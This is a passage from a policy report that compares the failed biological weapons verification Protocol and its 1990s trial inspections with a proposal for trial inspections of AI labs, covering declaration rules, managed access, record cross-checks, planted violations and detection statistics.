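The stated reasons may not be the whole explanation. Donald Mahley, the ambassador who led the American delegation, later said the Protocol had never been a priority for senior American leaders. The neglect of the 1999 law under two presidents fits that account.

Major differences between states and scepticism from industry also hampered the talks, according to NTI, a Washington group that works on nuclear and biological threats. Mahley told Congress in 2000 that "radical non-aligned states" wanted guaranteed access to technology with both civilian and military uses, a demand the United States would not accept. His account is partisan, but states did disagree over export controls, and the other states might not have agreed on the compromise text even if Washington had supported it.

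Better trials could have helped with some of this. The American chemical industry held seven trial inspections and afterwards campaigned for the chemical treaty, saying it would protect confidential business information. Trials at American drug companies might have reassured some of them too. But chemical companies had more to gain from inspections, because some had made poison gas in the past and wanted inspectors to clear their names. Drug companies had no such history, and one of CSIS's experts said they had "nothing to gain and everything to lose" by hosting a trial.

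Planted violations would have tested the American claim that visits could not detect or deter cheating. The results might well have supported it, at least for a two-day visit by four people. That would still have been useful, because negotiators could have asked for longer visits and larger teams while the text was still being drafted. No trial could have settled the dispute over export controls or made senior officials care about the Protocol. Trials in the United States in the mid-1990s might have produced a stronger draft and made industry less hostile. The 1999 law came only 20 months before the rejection, so trials under it would probably have been too late to save the Protocol.

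### What survived

CSIS's 2004 plan was the most detailed attempt to fill the gaps in the evidence. Its 14 experts wanted to find out whether inspectors could tell a legitimate plant from a weapons site. They proposed that teams of six to eight inspectors spend about five days on site. The inspectors would first tour the site for at least a day, then take a sample of the final product and compare overlapping documents with what staff told them. They would look for oddities such as recent unexplained demolition or employees who could not describe their routine work.

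The plan made several concessions to nervous companies. The host could approve the inspectors, place an observer on the team and remain anonymous in the published report. Early trials would cover either manufacturing or development, and the organisers would add planted evidence and uncooperative behaviour only in later trials, with the host's permission. The experts admitted that neither the American government nor the industry was inclined to try it.

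Some governments instead opened sites voluntarily. Germany hosted an exercise in Munich in 2016, and in 2018 Georgia invited foreign experts to the Lugar Center, a public-health laboratory in Tbilisi. Such visits can answer rumours and build working relationships between scientists, but their limits are much the same as those of the 1990s trials, because the host decides whether and when to invite anyone.

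Formal discussion of verification has also resumed. *How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance* (Revill, 2024) describes a three-day session of the BWC working group in December 2023 that moved past the old impasse over the Protocol. Delegates discussed methods that the Ad Hoc Group had lacked, including searches of public data and microbial forensics, which traces the origin of a microbe. Revill still saw a gap between what was technically possible and what member states would accept.

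The agenda has meanwhile grown. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026) argues that new measures must also cover threats to agriculture and materiel, and risks that AI makes worse. The working group was meeting in Geneva again on 7 December 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told it in a video message that the convention still provides no way to verify compliance, according to *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

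## How to run a trial inspection of an AI lab before a treaty exists

### Who has proposed what

Several authors have proposed inspecting AI labs, but few have said much about rehearsing the inspections. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, includes trials in his plan for an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate. States would build the agency in five phases. Trial inspections of data centres come last, after joint testing of models, common standards and remote monitoring. Inspectors would visit only the largest data centres, and might check only a random sample of chips or racks (the cabinets that hold the computers) for tampering with the monitoring equipment. Belfield cites the American drug industry's lobbying against the Protocol as a reason to protect trade secrets.

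*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, August 2026) describes a much more intrusive proposal called "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could question staff, enter data centres and read messages, work logs, code and records of computer use, but not change anything. They would inevitably learn trade secrets. The article argues that governments can already steal most of these through hacking or bribery. That argument might persuade a government, but the drug companies' behaviour in the 1990s suggests that it won't persuade AI companies.

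*Verification for International AI Governance* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) concludes that states could probably verify many international AI agreements without speculative technology, and could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari of Uppsala University, compares 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties and recommends continuous monitoring of computing, with on-site inspections as a backstop.

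*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) uses the BWC as an example of a treaty that relied on self-reporting and missed the Soviet weapons programme. The practice inspections of the 1990s do not seem to have featured in the debate, so the comparison here is this report's own.

### What access already exists

In the United States, AI companies voluntarily let the government test unreleased models. The government's AI testing centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, and developers often gave it models with their safeguards reduced or removed. But ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the centre's budget is only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British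 counterpart's, and that it has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

A bill from Senator Mark Warner would make access compulsory. Companies would have to give the National Security Agency a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) at least 21 days before release, or face fines of at least $100,000 a day. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) notes that the agency would have no power to block a release, and judges the bill unlikely to pass in its current form before the session ends.

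These arrangements all involve testing models rather than inspecting labs. A test measures what a model can do, while an inspection checks whether the lab is doing what it says, for example whether it is training a second, undisclosed model or whether staff follow the company's written safety procedures. Similarly, a regulator who tests a batch of vaccine learns about that batch but not about what else the plant makes.

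Ough (2026), in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in September 2026 to give outside evaluators desks, badges and access to the company's training and safety procedures. Six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have also agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the agreement is voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

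No government or company appears to have published a mock inspection of a whole AI lab. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop in Berkeley where about 40 people discussed small demonstrations of equipment for checking what a data centre's computers are doing, but did not rehearse an inspection.

### Choosing a rule and writing the declaration

The organisers should start with one rule that inspectors can check with a yes-or-no answer. The biological inspectors had to judge whether a site's work made sense for its stated purpose, which was hard to score. A rule against "dangerous research" would be hard to score for the same reason. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers a rule that is easier to check, which requires a lab to declare every training run that uses more than a set amount of computation. Other candidates are a ban on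 AI systems starting training runs without human approval and Belfield's ban on tampering with monitoring equipment.

The declaration rule is a good choice for a trial because the training runs it covers leave traces in hardware, electricity use, records and people's memories. But the rule will become outdated quickly. As training methods become more efficient, a run below the threshold may produce a model that the rule was meant to catch. Daley notes that a model can also gain abilities by doing more computation when it answers, without a new training run. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the cycle of change in AI at 6 to 24 months, whereas the chemical treaty's 1997 procedures still largely work. A trial can therefore show whether inspectors can check a rule, but not whether the rule will still be useful in two years.

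A trial can show whether inspectors are able to check a rule, but not whether the rule will still be worth checking in two years.

Before the visit, the organisers can give the lab and the inspectors a few invented cases and ask which ones break the rule. If their answers differ, the rule is not ready.

The lab then fills in a declaration. The 1998 draft Protocol used ranges and yes-or-no questions to keep trade secrets off its form, and an AI form could do the same. It might ask for the number of chips in broad bands, the data centres and rented cloud services the lab uses, the dates of each large training run and the location of the logs. The form also has to define a run, because a company can pause training and restart it, or split the work between sites. Daley lists how to count distributed runs among the questions negotiators will dispute. If the definition is unclear, inspectors could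 spend their first morning arguing about what counts as one run, which is the kind of failure Canada warned about.

### Picking the site and the team

A trial inspection should cover both the data centre and the lab's offices. Inspectors who see only the data centre may learn that the chips were busy but not why, because the people, the code and most of the explanations are in the offices. The British found that visual checks were of little use without interviews and records.

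The trial should also cover a second data centre or a rented cloud account. A lab can send a job to another data centre far more easily than a biological weapons programme could move to an undeclared site, because the programme needed equipment and trained staff there. Large runs still need many chips, and AI Frontiers suggests comparing chip makers' sales records with the chips that labs declare. A trial could do this on a small scale by matching one year's invoices to the racks on the floor. If the host will show only one building and won't identify its other computing, the inspectors cannot check the rule.

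The easiest arrangement is for a government to inspect a willing lab in its own country. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues) recommends government-to-lab oversight as the near-term priority. A joint trial with foreign inspectors could follow, like the one Britain and Brazil held in São Paulo. A trial between the United States and China would be harder, but researchers from both countries are at least discussing the subject. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines what the two governments could verify together.

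Staff will be expensive. Erik Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A week-long trial can borrow people from universities or government institutes, but a permanent inspectorate cannot rely on borrowed staff. An engineer on loan from a rival lab would alarm the host, for the same reason that British industry preferred full-time inspectors. The team needs someone who can read training code, someone who knows data-centre hardware and someone experienced in interviewing reluctant witnesses. It must also be able to understand the logs without the host's escorts explaining them.

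### Setting notice and managed access

The proposed notice for the biological visits ranged from 24 hours to two weeks. Organizers of a trial can announce the week in advance, so that managers are available, but keep the choice of records and racks secret until the inspectors arrive. The lab should stop deleting logs as soon as it receives notice.

Under managed access, inspectors could read records on the lab's own machines without taking copies. They would choose entries at random, and staff would mask details of the model's design. Where a search might expose too much, inspectors would write the query and watch a member of staff run it. The weights would stay where they are, because they are easy to copy. Drug companies had a similar fear that their strains of bacteria would be copied, so the problem is not unique to AI.

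The risk that harmless facts will reveal a secret when combined is greater for an AI lab than it was for the British companies. Daley warns that even summary records can reveal the pace of a lab's experiments, and that a rival could analyse stored data later with better AI. To measure this risk in a trial, an independent engineer bound to secrecy could take the inspectors' notes after the visit and try to work out agreed secrets, such as the size of the next model. Something similar happened by accident in Britain's chemical trials, when a nuclear scientist on the team failed to work out a building's purpose.

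The host and inspectors should agree on these limits before the inspection. Negotiating access to each room and file on the day would repeat the mistake of the early British hosts, whose secrecy made them look guilty.

### Inspecting

Canada's cross-referencing method suits an AI lab well. To check for undeclared runs, inspectors can compare the declaration with the job logs, the electricity bills, the chip inventory and what engineers say they worked on. An AI lab's records may be much fuller than a vaccine plant's paper files. AI Frontiers says that most AI companies record employees' screens and keystrokes and keep logs of their experiments, and suggests that AI agents could search these records for violations.

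If the same software produces the job log, the usage report and the monthly summary, someone who alters the source data will alter all three, so comparing them will not reveal the change. Inspectors therefore need some records that the lab does not control, such as the electricity company's meter readings or the chip supplier's invoices. They should also be wary of relying on the lab's own AI to search its files.

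Random checks of hardware can add to this, and an illustrative calculation shows how much. Suppose that someone has tampered with 1% of the racks in a very large data centre, and that inspectors check 300 at random. The chance that they pick at least one tampered rack is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%.

This is reassuring, because 300 racks may be a small share of the total. But the figure holds only if the check always detects tampering and the host has no time to swap a rack after the inspectors choose it. If the check works only half the time, the chance of a discovery falls to about 78%. If the tampering affects only 0.1% of the racks, the chance falls to about 26% even with a perfect check. The calculation also doesn't cover racks in another building.

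### Planting violations and scoring the result

The biological trials produced no published detection rate, so planted violations are the most important addition. To test the declaration rule, a few people at the lab could start a harmless dummy job that uses enough chips to count as a large run, leave it off the declaration, and give it a misleading name in the log. They could also disconnect a monitoring device or remove an invoice. Before the visit, they should give an outside referee a sealed list of the planted violations, without telling the inspectors or their escorts what is on it. Some visits should have no planted violations, to measure how often inspectors accuse an honest lab.

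Small trials give weak evidence even when they go perfectly. As another illustration, suppose that inspectors find five of five planted violations. The one-sided 95% lower bound on their detection rate is

0.05^(1/5) ≈ 55%.

Inspectors who catch only 55% of violations would have about a 5% chance of finding all five. If they find four of the five, the lower bound on their detection rate drops from 55% to about 34%. To support a claim that they catch at least 90%, they would need to find 29 out of 29.

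Even these bounds are generous, because they treat the violations as independent and equally hard to find, while five violations in one visit share the same team, site and week. Inspectors who know that a trial may contain planted violations will probably look harder than they would on a routine visit, and a government with a year to hide something will hide it better than a few employees with an afternoon. The organisers should therefore report each miss and vary the difficulty, since the violations are probably too easy if the inspectors find all of them on every visit.

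The score should also include false accusations, staff hours, lost computing time, refused requests and anything the independent engineer learned from the notes. Burden and secrecy were serious concerns in the biological trials too, but these measures express them in numbers that an opponent can check.

### Publishing

The governments that ran the biological trials wrote their own brief reports. An AI trial should instead have an independent author and a publication date agreed before the visit. The host can correct errors and remove trade secrets but should not be able to block the findings. Amodei's pledge is a useful standard because it would let evaluators publish findings about "the access they received or didn't receive". Daley recommends disclosing who funded a test and giving confidence intervals, while withholding details that would help someone cheat.

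Trial inspections are harder in some ways when there are so few leading companies. CSIS's plan would have let host companies remain anonymous, but with perhaps half a dozen candidates, readers could probably guess which AI lab had taken part. One refusal would also leave out a large share of the industry. But an inspectorate could visit every leading lab several times a year, whereas a biological plant might have waited decades for a visit.

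A trial inspection report loses most of its value if it omits the number of planted violations or the list of refused requests, even if it describes the visit as constructive.

### The case for starting now

A trial inspection is most useful while people can still change the rules. Congress ordered its trial inspections of biological facilities when it was probably already too late to save the Protocol. Daley makes a similar point from nuclear history, where an international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods later used in the nuclear test ban treaty's monitoring system. He thinks the work on AI cannot take that long and suggests short, repeated exercises, which countries could begin separately or unofficially.

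Another reason to run a trial soon is that six companies are about to hire auditors, and Anthropic has promised evaluators a place in its offices. The auditors and evaluators will develop habits and make agreements about access, whether or not anyone has tested these first. A trial in the next few months could shape the agreements, but in two years the companies might already have settled them on their own terms.

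### The case against

Trial inspections can also become a substitute for rules. A company that has hosted a successful trial can tell legislators that voluntary access works, and a government can announce another trial whenever someone asks for a law. Ough suggests that Amodei's offer might last partly because it could discourage legislators from regulating the labs. He also recalls that OpenAI dissolved its "Superalignment" safety unit within a year of announcing it. A voluntary trial could end just as easily once it had served its political purpose.

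False comfort may be worse than delay. The first host will probably be a lab that expects to do well, and the public may take its good result as evidence about labs that refused. Daley also notes that if inspectors discover a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model, their finding is informative but too late to be a warning. An annual visit could do well at finding planted violations and still come far too late to warn of a real one.

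Better evidence might even make agreement harder. In Daley's account, fear of spying leads a state to restrict access, the restrictions leave doubt about compliance, and opponents use the doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. A published detection rate of 55% would help those opponents argue their case. Still, the American government had no such number when it rejected the biological Protocol as ineffective, so withholding the evidence would do little to protect an agreement.

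The more serious objection is that trials could delay legislation, but laws need not wait for them. Congress could require access to models, or require labs to keep logs, while inspectors learn from trials how to use them. The organisers could also set an end date and say in advance which results would lead them to recommend compulsory inspections and which would lead them to abandon the method. Starting now seems better than waiting if those conditions are met. Otherwise, a government with little money for testing would probably do better to spend it on the models it can already examine.
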